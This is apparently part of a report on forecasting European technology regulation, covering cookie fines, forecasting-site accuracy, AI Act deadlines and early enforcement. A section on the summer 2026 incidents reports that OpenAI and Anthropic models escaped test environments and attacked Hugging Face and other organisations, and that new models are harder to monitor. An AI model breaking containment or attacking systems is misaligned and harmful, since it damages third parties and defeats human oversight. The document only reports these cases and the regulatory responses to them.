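In January 2017 the European Commission proposed replacing the ePrivacy Directive with an ePrivacy Regulation, which would have applied directly in every member state from May 2018, alongside the GDPR. Many people treated the date as settled, and Consult Hyperion's 2017 report on bank fines put the regulation on its chart for that month. Parliament and the Council never agreed on a text, and the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

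The error in this forecast cannot be given as a number of months early or late, because the event never happened. The device deadlines were in a law the EU had already adopted, but the May 2018 date appeared only in a proposal, so anyone who used it needed to allow for the chance that no law would follow. The CNIL did so. In both of its 2019 announcements, it said that the regulation would not arrive in the short term and gave this as a reason to update its own guidance without waiting. Companies that put off their preparations until the EU agreed on a new law would have been unprepared for the French fines.

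The Commission is now trying again. In November 2025 it proposed moving the cookie rules into the GDPR as a new Article 88a, so that only the GDPR would apply where cookies involve personal data, according to Taylor Wessing. This would presumably have ended the CNIL's freedom to act alone. A new Article 88b would have obliged websites to respect an automatic signal from visitors' browsers, which could have replaced many banners.

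The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after a first attempt failed. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they deleted both articles. Their version lists six purposes that need no consent, such as measuring advertisements matched only to the page they appear on. Websites would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. According to noyb, Max Schrems accused the governments of giving in to lobbying by the tracking industry.

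Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, cites an expected date of February 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI came from the same package and is already law, but it had a fixed deadline, which the cookie proposal lacks. Given that difference and the ePrivacy Regulation's history, forecasters should allow a substantial chance that the cookie proposal fails or takes years.

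### What forecasters could have known

In 2012 the best available forecast of British cookie fines came from the regulator itself. Smith had called them "most unlikely", and the ICO told journalists that it would not treat reports about individual websites as individual complaints. Someone who gave a 5% chance of a cookie fine by that December would have had a Brier score of 0.0025, compared with 0.49 for a reader who took the "clampdown" headline seriously and said 70%. Regulators can change course, so Smith's statement was a much weaker guide to 2020 than to 2012.

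By July 2019 there was good evidence that France was moving toward enforcement. The CNIL had published new rules, a compliance period and a plan to inspect afterwards. Its GDPR fine on Google that January had also partly concerned consent. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2019) correctly concluded from the announced dates that the transition periods set an agenda for enforcement. It expected active investigations of advertising technology companies by 2020.

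Guidelines with a dated compliance period are therefore a useful sign of coming fines, but they can easily mislead. In the UK, the ICO also issued guidance and announced a one-year grace period in 2011, and no cookie fines followed in 2012. The difference was that the CNIL promised inspections after the period ended, while the ICO told companies that fines would still be unlikely. Changes to a regulator's own website are also an unreliable sign. In June 2019 both authorities stopped setting trackers on their own sites without active consent, but only the CNIL went on to issue large cookie fines.

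A forecaster could also have estimated a date from the French plan, which called for a final recommendation by the end of March 2020 and inspections six months later, at the end of September. The fines came a little over two months after that. The estimate would have been close partly by luck, because the recommendation was six months late and the fines concerned the old duty to ask before setting cookies, which the grace period did not cover. Fieldfisher's *France's updated cookie guidance* noted in October 2020 that such duties were immediately enforceable, yet still expected proactive enforcement to begin the following year.

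## Did forecasting crowds do better?

Law firms and consultancies rarely attach probabilities to their predictions, so most of their forecasts can't be given a Brier score. Forecasting sites publish almost nothing but probabilities. On twelve resolved questions about technology regulation, the crowds averaged a Brier score of 0.016, where lower is better and answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. But the crowds' score uses the last forecast before each question closed, when there was often little left to predict.

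### The forecasts at closing

The twelve questions come from three sites. Metaculus publishes a time-weighted median of its users' estimates, so one extreme estimate has little effect on it. Good Judgment Open is the public site of Good Judgment, a company known for its "Superforecasters". The American research organisation RAND ran the third, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has closed but left a public archive.

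The oldest question, Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2018, will the European Commission find Google liable* (2017), ended with the €2.42bn fine over Google's search results. Metaculus' *Will the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bite a big company?* (2018) and RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the French data protection authority (CNIL) announce a fine* (2022) concern data protection penalties. The RAND question is about Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition database from photographs of people who had not consented.

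Four questions follow AI laws through the legislature. Three are about the EU's AI Act: Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023), Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023), and *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* by RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023). (Foundation models are large models usable for many tasks.) The fourth, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation*, covers the United States. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI's ChatGPT be generally available in the European Union* (2023) is about access to a product. The last four questions concern American attempts to ban TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, and include Metaculus' *Will the United States government either ban TikTok or force a sale*.

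| Question | Site | Opened | Final forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission finds Google liable before 2018 | Good Judgment Open | March 2017 | 97% | yes | 0.0009 |
| GDPR "bites" a big company by March 2019 | Metaculus | August 2018 | 87% | yes | 0.0169 |
| French fine for Clearview before 31 July 2022 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | May 2022 | 1% | no | 0.0001 |
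| US law to ban TikTok before 15 January 2023 | Good Judgment Open | – | 6.45% | no | 0.0042 |
| Parliament backs AI Act mandate before 16 June 2023 | Metaculus | June 2023 | 62% | yes | 0.1444 |
| US law enabling a TikTok ban before 2024 | Good Judgment Open | 2023 | 1% | no | 0.0001 |
| AI Act published before 25 May 2024 | Good Judgment Open | December 2023 | 16% | no | 0.0256 |
| ChatGPT available in the EU on 30 June 2024 | Metaculus | May 2023 | 99% | yes | 0.0001 |
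| AI Act regulates foundation models | Metaculus | October 2023 | 99% | yes | 0.0001 |
| US bans TikTok or forces a sale before 2025 | Metaculus | – | 99% | yes | 0.0001 |
| Court blocks the TikTok law before 21 January 2025 | Good Judgment Open | 2024 | 2% | no | 0.0004 |
| US federal AI law before 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 2025 | 1% | no | 0.0001 |

Every final forecast was on the right side of 50%. The question on the Parliament's mandate accounts for three quarters of the total error, and the other eleven have an average error of 0.004. Twelve questions are too few to show whether the crowds were well calibrated, that is, whether events they called 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. If all twelve probabilities were exactly right and the questions were independent, a crowd would have a 38% chance of no misses. But the questions aren't independent, since a third of them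 are about the same app.

Metaculus also has a question with a date for an answer, *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (PhilippSchoenegger, 2021), which opened in December 2021. The crowd's final answer was 30 May 2024, nine days after the correct date of 21 May. The Parliament and the member states had reached a political agreement the previous December, so by May the crowd was only guessing when they would finish the formalities. That makes the nine-day error a poor comparison with medical device deadlines that slipped by years. A better test of foresight would be the date the crowd gave in 2021, when the law was still an early proposal.

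### How much the last forecast flatters

The Clearview question shows how a forecast's score can improve just because the deadline gets closer. When the question opened on 26 May 2022, the CNIL's president had recently said that the authority was considering penalties. The deadline was 66 days away, or about 2.2 months. A forecaster who put the chance of a fine at 15% a month would have given a probability of 1 − 0.85^2.2, or roughly 30%. If no fine had come by the last day, the same forecaster would have said 0.5% without changing their view of the regulator, and their Brier score would have improved from 0.09 to almost nothing.

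The real crowd closed at 1% and was right. The CNIL fined Clearview €20m in October, less than three months after the deadline. The question covered only one summer, so the 1% did not mean Clearview was safe from a later fine.

For the GDPR question, Metaculus publishes enough to estimate what the crowd thought before the end. Its baseline score compares a forecast with a permanent 50%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the score for a yes-or-no question as

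score = 100 × (ln *p* − ln 0.5) ÷ ln 2 = 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*)

where *p* is the probability given to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100. The site calculates this for every moment the question is open and averages the results.

A steady 87% forecast would have scored 80. The crowd scored 16.0, equivalent to a steady 56% (*p* = 2^(−0.84)). That gives a Brier score of 0.195 instead of 0.017, not much better than the 0.25 for a constant 50% forecast. The crowd's score is typical for the site, where the median baseline score on yes-or-no questions is 17.

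The 56% is a geometric mean, because the site averages logarithms, and the ordinary average may have been somewhat higher. For example, a crowd that said 35% for half the time and 90% for the other half would score about 17, but its ordinary average would be 62.5%. The conversion gives a fair idea of the crowd's confidence over the whole period, but it can't show how that confidence changed.

The French fine on Google came in January 2019, with about a quarter of the question's life still to run. If the crowd stood at 87% from then on, its forecasts before the fine were equivalent to a steady 48%. If Metaculus instead treated the question as settled in January and counted zeros for the remaining weeks, the figure is 58%. Either way, the crowd did about as well as a coin toss in the five months before the fine, when a forecast would have been useful.

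The crowd's forecast was only 87% when the question closed, which is odd because one of the world's largest companies had been fined €50m two months earlier. Some forecasters may have doubted that the fine met the question's definition of a "bite", and others probably never updated their forecasts.

A reader who believed the consultancies in 2017 and put the chance at 95% would have beaten the crowd here, with a Brier score of 0.0025, but would also have expected billions of euros in fines on banks. The Metaculus question was only about whether at least one large company would be fined, not about the total, so it tested the part of the consultancies' warnings that turned out to be right.

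The same conversion works for two of the other Metaculus questions:

| Question | Final forecast | Baseline score | Equivalent steady forecast | Brier score, final | Brier score, steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR "bites" a big company | 87% | 16.0 | 56% | 0.017 | 0.195 |
| Parliament backs AI Act mandate | 62% | 36.6 | 64% | 0.144 | 0.127 |
| ChatGPT available in the EU | 99% | 93.1 | 95% | 0.0001 | 0.002 |

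The average Brier score for the three questions doubles, from 0.054 to 0.108. The final forecast on the Parliament's mandate was slightly worse than the steady equivalent, probably because the question was open for only 13 days and the crowd had little time to learn. The crowd was confident and right about ChatGPT from early on, for more than a year.

Baseline scores are a misleading guide to the crowd's average forecast when a question resolves early. The TikTok question closed at 99% with a score of only 8.0, which would convert to 53%. It was due to run until the end of 2024, but a law to ban the app or force its sale passed that April. Metaculus counts the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date as zero, which pulls the average towards the score of a 50% forecast. The rule is sensible because a question such as "will this happen before 2025?" can resolve early only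 as a yes. Without the zeros, a forecaster could gain points by saying 99% at the start and something much lower later.

Manifold is a site where people trade on outcomes with play money. In September 2024, midway through its run, Manifold's question *Will the EU announce the creation of a new agency*, about a body to oversee the AI Act, stood at 32%. Manifold resolved it as a yes, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.46, worse than any final forecast in the first table. The Commission's AI Office already existed by that September, so the error presumably reflects doubt about whether a department of the Commission was an "agency" more than a misjudgment of what the EU would do.

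### When the wording decides the result

Manifold's *Will x.com (formerly Twitter) be forced to restrict access to EU users* resolved yes in January 2026, although X never had to shut out its European users. Under the market's rules, any one of four events was enough, including a fine of at least €50m under the Digital Services Act. The €120m fine of December 2025 met that condition, so someone who had read only the title and correctly predicted that X would stay open in Europe would have lost.

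The same fine didn't count toward a Metaculus question that skmmcj (2025) opened that October, *Will the EU impose a Digital Markets Act fine during Q4 2025?*, because it was imposed under a different law. Both of the year's fines under the Digital Markets Act had come in April, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes 2025 report on the Digital Markets Act implementation* (2026). In November the Commission opened another case against Google under the act, about how its search engine treats news publishers, as eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments* reports, but opening a case isn't a fine. So a forecaster who correctly expected a nine-figure EU penalty on an American platform before Christmas would still have been wrong on Metaculus if they had answered yes.

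RAND's question on a US federal AI law had unusually careful criteria. A law had to mention AI explicitly and create binding requirements, such as safety standards or banned uses. Executive orders, research funding and general privacy laws didn't count. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers the publication of intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, had already passed both chambers of Congress, but according to the question's background note it did not regulate AI systems directly. The 1% was a good forecast of a comprehensive AI law, but the operator of a website that hosts user images would have been wrong to take it as a forecast of no new duties.

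The 99% forecast on TikTok was right, because Congress did pass a law requiring ByteDance to sell the app or face a ban. In January 2025, however, Fortune (2025) reported that the Biden administration would not enforce the law and would leave the app's fate to Donald Trump. Manifold's *At EOY 2025, will ByteDance own the American version of TikTok?* then resolved yes. A company planning around the "ban or forced sale" forecast would have prepared for an event that still had not happened a year after the deadline.

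Wording matters most for the AI Act, because traders are still forecasting its enforcement. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action* put the chance of action against a leading AI developer that year at 63%. Even a formal request for information counts under the market's rules, provided that an authority announces it publicly and it concerns a developer whose model the act classes as posing systemic risk.

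The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, publicly confirmed the requests without naming the companies (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The market should therefore resolve yes, although a strict reader might want an official statement that names a company.

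If the market resolves yes, the 63% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.14. If the market had required a fine, it would almost certainly resolve no, because the Commission's power to fine began only in August and even the French GDPR fine on Google took eight months. The same forecast would then score 0.40. Either version could fairly be titled "enforcement action", and a newspaper quoting the 63% would probably leave out the resolution rules.

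### Few people, little money and short horizons

That 63% came from eleven traders, who had traded a total of 227 units of Manifold's play money. New users start with 1,000 units, so one newcomer could have traded more than all eleven combined. The AI agency market had five traders and a volume of 75 units, and its most successful trader made 12. Prices in markets this small are closer to the opinion of a few interested people than to the judgement of a crowd.

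The other sites had more participants, but their questions about regulation were not especially popular. Good Judgment Open's question on publication of the AI Act attracted 40 forecasters, compared with an average of 156 for the site's older questions. Seventy people made 201 forecasts on the Clearview fine, an average of fewer than three each over two months. The number of forecasters can also be misleading. Metaculus' *Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (2025), on which models would officially count as posing systemic risk, shows 85 forecasters and a forecast of 35%, but it was open for a single day and the 85 include bots.

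More traders don't guarantee a usable forecast. About 600 people traded 270,000 units on Manifold's *If the TikTok ban takes effect, will ByteDance divest it*, and they put the chance of a shutdown at 64% and a sale at 36%. The market resolved as not applicable. Questions that resolve this way can't be scored, but leaving them out removes some of the cases in which the crowd was wrong about what would happen.

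The greatest weakness is the short horizon. Most questions in the first table with a known opening date were due to close within about a year of opening. The exception, on foundation models, could have run for more than two years, but the published text of the AI Act settled it after nine months. By comparison, Meta's GDPR fines took 55 months, and the failure of the May 2024 medical device deadline was predictable 29 months ahead. A company needs a forecast that early, before it has hired staff or redesigned a product, but none of the twelve questions was open that far ahead. None was about medical devices or cookie fines either.

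Forecasters get rewards sooner from a competition that closes within the same season than from a question that stays open for years. The question about a Digital Markets Act fine, part of the Metaculus Cup, ran for eight weeks and drew 85 forecasters. Metaculus' *What will be the largest GDPR fine before 2031* (2024) had drawn five. They estimated €2.62bn, more than twice the current record of €1.2bn.

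## How has the AI Act's timetable held up, and who acted first against AI companies?

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and set dates for its main duties up to three years away. The dates for banned practices, for general-purpose models and for the Commission's power to fine their developers all held. In July 2026, legislators used the Digital Omnibus on AI to postpone the rules for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months. By then, authorities using much older laws had acted against AI companies, in some cases before the AI Act existed.

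### The dates one by one

| Rule | Date in the 2024 act | Date now | Slip in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on prohibited practices, and staff training in AI | 2 February 2025 | unchanged | 0 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged | 0 |
| Commission's power to fine those developers | 2 August 2026 | unchanged | 0 |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | unchanged | 0 |
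| Machine-readable marks on AI content, systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 |
| National test environments for AI ("sandboxes") | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 |
| High-risk systems, listed uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 |

The dates come from a comparison by the law firm Cooley and from the official text of the omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The eight dates slipped by 5.5 months on average, but that figure describes none of them well, since four did not move and three moved by a year or more. The average will rise if the dates still to come are postponed again. The 2024 act had already given existing public-sector systems until August 2030, so the move from August 2026 to August 2030 that Cooley's table shows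 for public authorities' systems was not a postponement.

A rule taking effect on time did not mean it was enforced. The bans took effect in February 2025, but Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission announced their enforcement only for August 2026. For those 18 months, a company that used a banned system ran little risk of a penalty. The omnibus also weakened the training duty, which has the same start date. Companies used to have to take measures to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they must support their staff's learning and need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

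The duties for general-purpose models followed a similar course. By the day before they took effect in 2025, the Commission had published guidelines on which models they covered, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. A model qualified if it could generate language and took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. Developers had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. For the first year, the Commission could ask them to comply but could not fine them. In late August 2026, just after that year ended, Euractiv reported that many developers had published only a sketchy summary or none.

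The omnibus also added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans began to apply on 2 December 2026, just over four months after the omnibus entered into force, and Cooley notes that they have no exemption for systems already on the market. Legislators also shortened a delay the Commission had proposed, giving existing systems until December 2026 instead of February 2027 to mark AI-generated content.

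### Why the high-risk rules moved

High-risk systems must meet requirements such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The act states these requirements in general terms and leaves the detail to technical standards written by European standards bodies. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. Without a standard, a company that makes software for ranking job applicants knows that its data must be good enough, but not which tests would prove it. According to Cooley, the standards were not available as the August 2026 deadline approached.

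National governments were late too. By 2 August 2025, each had to name the authorities that would supervise high-risk systems and make one of them a single contact point. By March 2026, only 8 of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. This is an indirect measure, since a government can have a working authority but be slow to notify the Commission. Still, a company in one of the other 19 countries might not have known whom to ask about its duties.

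A third problem was that products with built-in AI, and some biometric systems, may need a certificate from a notified body. A shortage of these organisations had already made the medical device deadlines unworkable.

The omnibus attributes the delay to late standards and late national authorities. Legislators have obvious motives for preferring that explanation to lobbying, but it is consistent with which dates moved. The rules on general-purpose models, which the Commission enforces itself, needed neither national authorities nor the high-risk standards. Their dates held, even though the code of practice meant to help developers comply was not final until July 2025, weeks before the duties began.

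This supports the official explanation, but it doesn't rule out lobbying. The high-risk rules apply to far more European companies than the rules for general-purpose models do, so pressure from industry could have produced the same pattern. Cooley reports that both industry and member states had raised serious concerns about the pace. Most member states were late in setting up supervision, and their lateness became an argument for the delay that governments approved in the Council.

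Most of this was foreseeable in August 2025, when governments missed their deadline a year before the high-risk duties were due. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025. From then on, the original date would probably change, but it remained legally binding. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the omnibus entered into force on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal. If the negotiations had lasted two weeks longer, the duties would have begun to apply with no standards to follow. Companies therefore had good reason to keep preparing for a deadline they expected to move.

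### From a flexible date to a fixed one

The Commission had first proposed a date that depended on progress. In its version, described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission would decide when standards and other compliance tools were ready. The rules for listed uses would begin six months after that decision, and the rules for products twelve months after it. The proposal also had final dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, on which the rules would begin whether or not the tools were ready:

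start for listed uses = the earlier of (decision + 6 months) and 2 December 2027

start for products = the earlier of (decision + 12 months) and 2 August 2028

The Commission's decision could bring the rules forward but not delay them. It had to come before 2 June 2027 to affect the listed uses, and before 2 August 2027 to affect products. If the Commission had declared the tools ready on 1 January 2027, a company selling hiring software would have had to comply from 1 July, five months earlier than it does now.

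Parliament and the Council both rejected the mechanism and made its final dates fixed. They hoped this would make the rules clearer and more predictable, a Parliament spokesperson said in Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*. These are the latest dates the Commission's proposal would have allowed, so the change gives companies certainty but removes the chance that the rules would start protecting people sooner.

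In return, legislators removed the Commission's decision on whether the standards were ready, which companies and campaigners would have lobbied over. Under the flexible date, outsiders would have had to forecast both the standards' progress and the Commission's judgement of them. Now that the date is fixed, they need to forecast only whether legislators will move it again.

Neither version provides for the tools being late again. Under the omnibus, the Commission is to have its supporting measures in place "in due time", and some of them have deadlines. Guidelines on combining the AI rules with existing product law are due by 1 August 2027, a year before the rules for products begin. Guidance on how companies should monitor their systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the rules for listed uses begin. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, welcomed the delay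 as pragmatic but pointed out that companies still depend on unfinished measures.

### Systems already on sale

When the high-risk rules start to apply on 2 December 2027, they will cover systems already on the market only if the design changes significantly after that date. The omnibus made clear that this exemption covers every copy of the same type and model. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can go on selling identical copies for years without meeting the new requirements.

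Every legacy medical device eventually needed a new certificate, but the AI Act sets no such final deadline except for systems meant for public authorities. Companies therefore have a reason to launch a system just before the rules apply and then leave its design alone. How much this matters depends on the product. An AI component in a lift may go unchanged for a decade, but few companies could sell hiring software for long without rebuilding it. The rule also leaves room for disputes between companies and authorities, since one side has to show that a change was significant. Pressure on companies is therefore likely to build gradually, with the first penalty for a high-risk system coming well after December 2027.

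### The first formal requests

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order companies to fix problems and fine them. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, wrote that the grace period was over. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the office also opened channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build products on someone else's model.

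Sources disagree about when the office first used these powers. On 26 August, Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. A spokesman confirmed the same day that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a Spanish blog post from TIC's en la Web, instead gives 1 September, the day the Commission confirmed the requests at its midday briefing. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported a public statement by Virkkunen that same day.

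The first requests therefore went out between Monday 24 August and Wednesday 26 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU and is well placed to know, gives 24 August, which was 22 days after the power to fine began. By comparison, the Commission sent its first requests under the Digital Services Act in October 2023, at least five weeks after the first platforms' duties began.

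In its requests, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It chose those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models about security. Virkkunen said the main concern was how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also wanted to know how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor the use of their models after release.

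Some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months. The list of recipients is therefore a poor guide to which companies the Commission suspects. A company may have received a request because the AI Office was worried about its model, or because the company had ignored emails about copyright.

Mätzler reports that the office titled the letters "Simple request for information" but found them less simple than the title suggests. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted and a deadline. Euractiv reports that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply. The maximum fine for a wrong, incomplete or missing answer is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, the same as for breaking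 the act's main duties. Under the Digital Services Act, the maximum for a misleading answer is a sixth of the maximum for breaking that law's main duties. The first AI Act fine on a model developer could therefore be for a bad answer, which is far easier to prove than poor risk management.

The AI Office is small for this work. A few dozen people now have to read answers from more than 30 companies. Forty of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the campaign group Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain wants strict enforcement, so its target may be high, and the two figures may not count the same jobs.

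The omnibus made the office the only supervisor of AI systems built on their maker's own model, such as a chatbot sold by the model's developer, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the office can inspect companies remotely or on site and recover its costs when it finds a breach. Delays by national authorities therefore matter less, at least for the best-known products. Having a single enforcer could also speed up decisions, as it did under the Digital Markets Act, if the office has enough staff.

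### Questions about the summer's incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then said that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

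By 9 October the Commission had sent both companies questions about these incidents, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. The AI Office had found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their security and risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

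The incidents happened during tests, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers them. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that a model under test had not yet reached the market. The Commission could reply that companies already selling advanced models must assess and reduce the risks from them, and that the hacking of a company is a sign of poor risk assessment wherever the model was running.

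According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), people familiar with the matter described that second argument to Bloomberg, saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the exemption covers the incidents, the Commission has little power over any developer during the period when it first discovers what a new model can do.

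As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings under the AI Act or fined any model developer. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings against both companies to open in December or January, two to four months after the October questions. The Commission's case against X opened about two months after the first requests under the Digital Services Act, and the fine took almost two more years.

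Virkkunen's statements are less useful for judging the timing. She said on 1 September that the Commission was ready to take every necessary step to make companies comply, and said almost the same in Dublin in October. Uuk reports that three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers signed an open letter urging EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

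### Reports of fines that did not happen

Some websites have described AI Act fines in February 2026, and others have told companies that the high-risk duties began to apply in August 2026. Both claims are wrong, or at least unsupported.

The Commission could not have fined a model developer in February, because its power to do so began in August. A national authority could in theory have fined a company over a banned practice, since the act's rules on national penalties had applied since August 2025. But by March most governments had not even notified the Commission of a contact point, and the Commission dated enforcement of the bans from August 2026. As of early December, no national fine under the act is on record either. A small fine in a single country would be easier to miss than a Commission decision, so any report of one should name the authority, the company and the decision. A fine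 by the AI Office would be harder to miss, because the omnibus requires the office to publish its decisions on the AI systems it supervises, including company names and any penalties.

The mistake about the high-risk duties is more understandable. August 2026 was the correct date until 27 July 2026, and many compliance guides written before then are still online. Readers can identify these guides by their publication date.

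Reliable outlets can also make the process look further along than it is. The October summary of Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic. Seven weeks later, the Commission had still not decided whether to open formal investigations. Anyone who scores a forecast about an "investigation" from such a report could be months too early, as was anyone who counted the fine announced against British Airways in 2019.

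### Italy and ChatGPT

Data protection authorities had been acting against AI companies for years by then. France's authority fined Clearview AI in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Italy's authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, four months after its release and before the European Parliament had settled its position on the AI Act. The first formal request under the act came almost 41 months after the Garante's action.

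The Garante used the GDPR to order OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no valid legal ground for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. A leak earlier that month had also exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, then published more information, gave people a way to object to the use of their data for training, and added an age check. It restored the service on 28 April, 29 days after the order.

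The Garante could act this fast partly because OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, so there was no lead authority to wait for. Each national authority could decide for itself, as the French one could with cookies. OpenAI set up in Ireland in early 2024, so a similar case now would go to the Irish authority first.

The Garante did not announce its €15m fine until 20 December 2024, nearly 21 months after the order. It also told OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy over the period in question. It appealed, and in March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine, so OpenAI owes nothing unless a higher court restores it.

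A forecaster would therefore have been right to predict that a European regulator would disrupt ChatGPT within six months of its release, but wrong to predict that OpenAI would have to pay a large fine in the same case within three years. The emergency order did not depend on a long investigation or a final ruling on the law, and it had its effect within days.

### Subpoenas in the United States

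The United States has no general AI law, but its consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has for decades used its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed in mid-October that it had sent subpoenas to both companies in an investigation it began that summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands.

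In the autumn of 2026, regulators using the EU's new AI law and a general American law on fair business had reached much the same stage. Both had sent formal questions to the same two companies, at least partly about safety incidents. The European questions rest on duties written for advanced AI models. The FTC has to fit its case into a broader rule, for example by showing that a company misled customers about how safe its product was, but it doesn't need to settle whether an AI law covers a model that is still being tested.

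The two routes also lead to different penalties. The FTC usually cannot seek a civil penalty for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It normally obtains an order that binds the company for years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. A forecast of the first FTC fine on an AI company could therefore miss when the agency's pressure is greatest. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models, but a count of fines would include neither effect.

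### Colorado's law

Colorado passed the first broad American state law on high-risk AI in May 2024, within days of the EU's final vote on the AI Act. The law covered similar uses to the Act. From 1 February 2026, companies that made or used AI for decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters were to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination.

In August 2025 Colorado's legislators postponed the duties in the state's AI law to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, before those duties took effect, they replaced the law with a narrower one that begins on 1 January 2027. If the new law counts as a continuation of the old one, the original date was at least 11 months too early. If it counts as a different law, the duties people were preparing for never arrived, as happened with the ePrivacy Regulation, which was due in May 2018.

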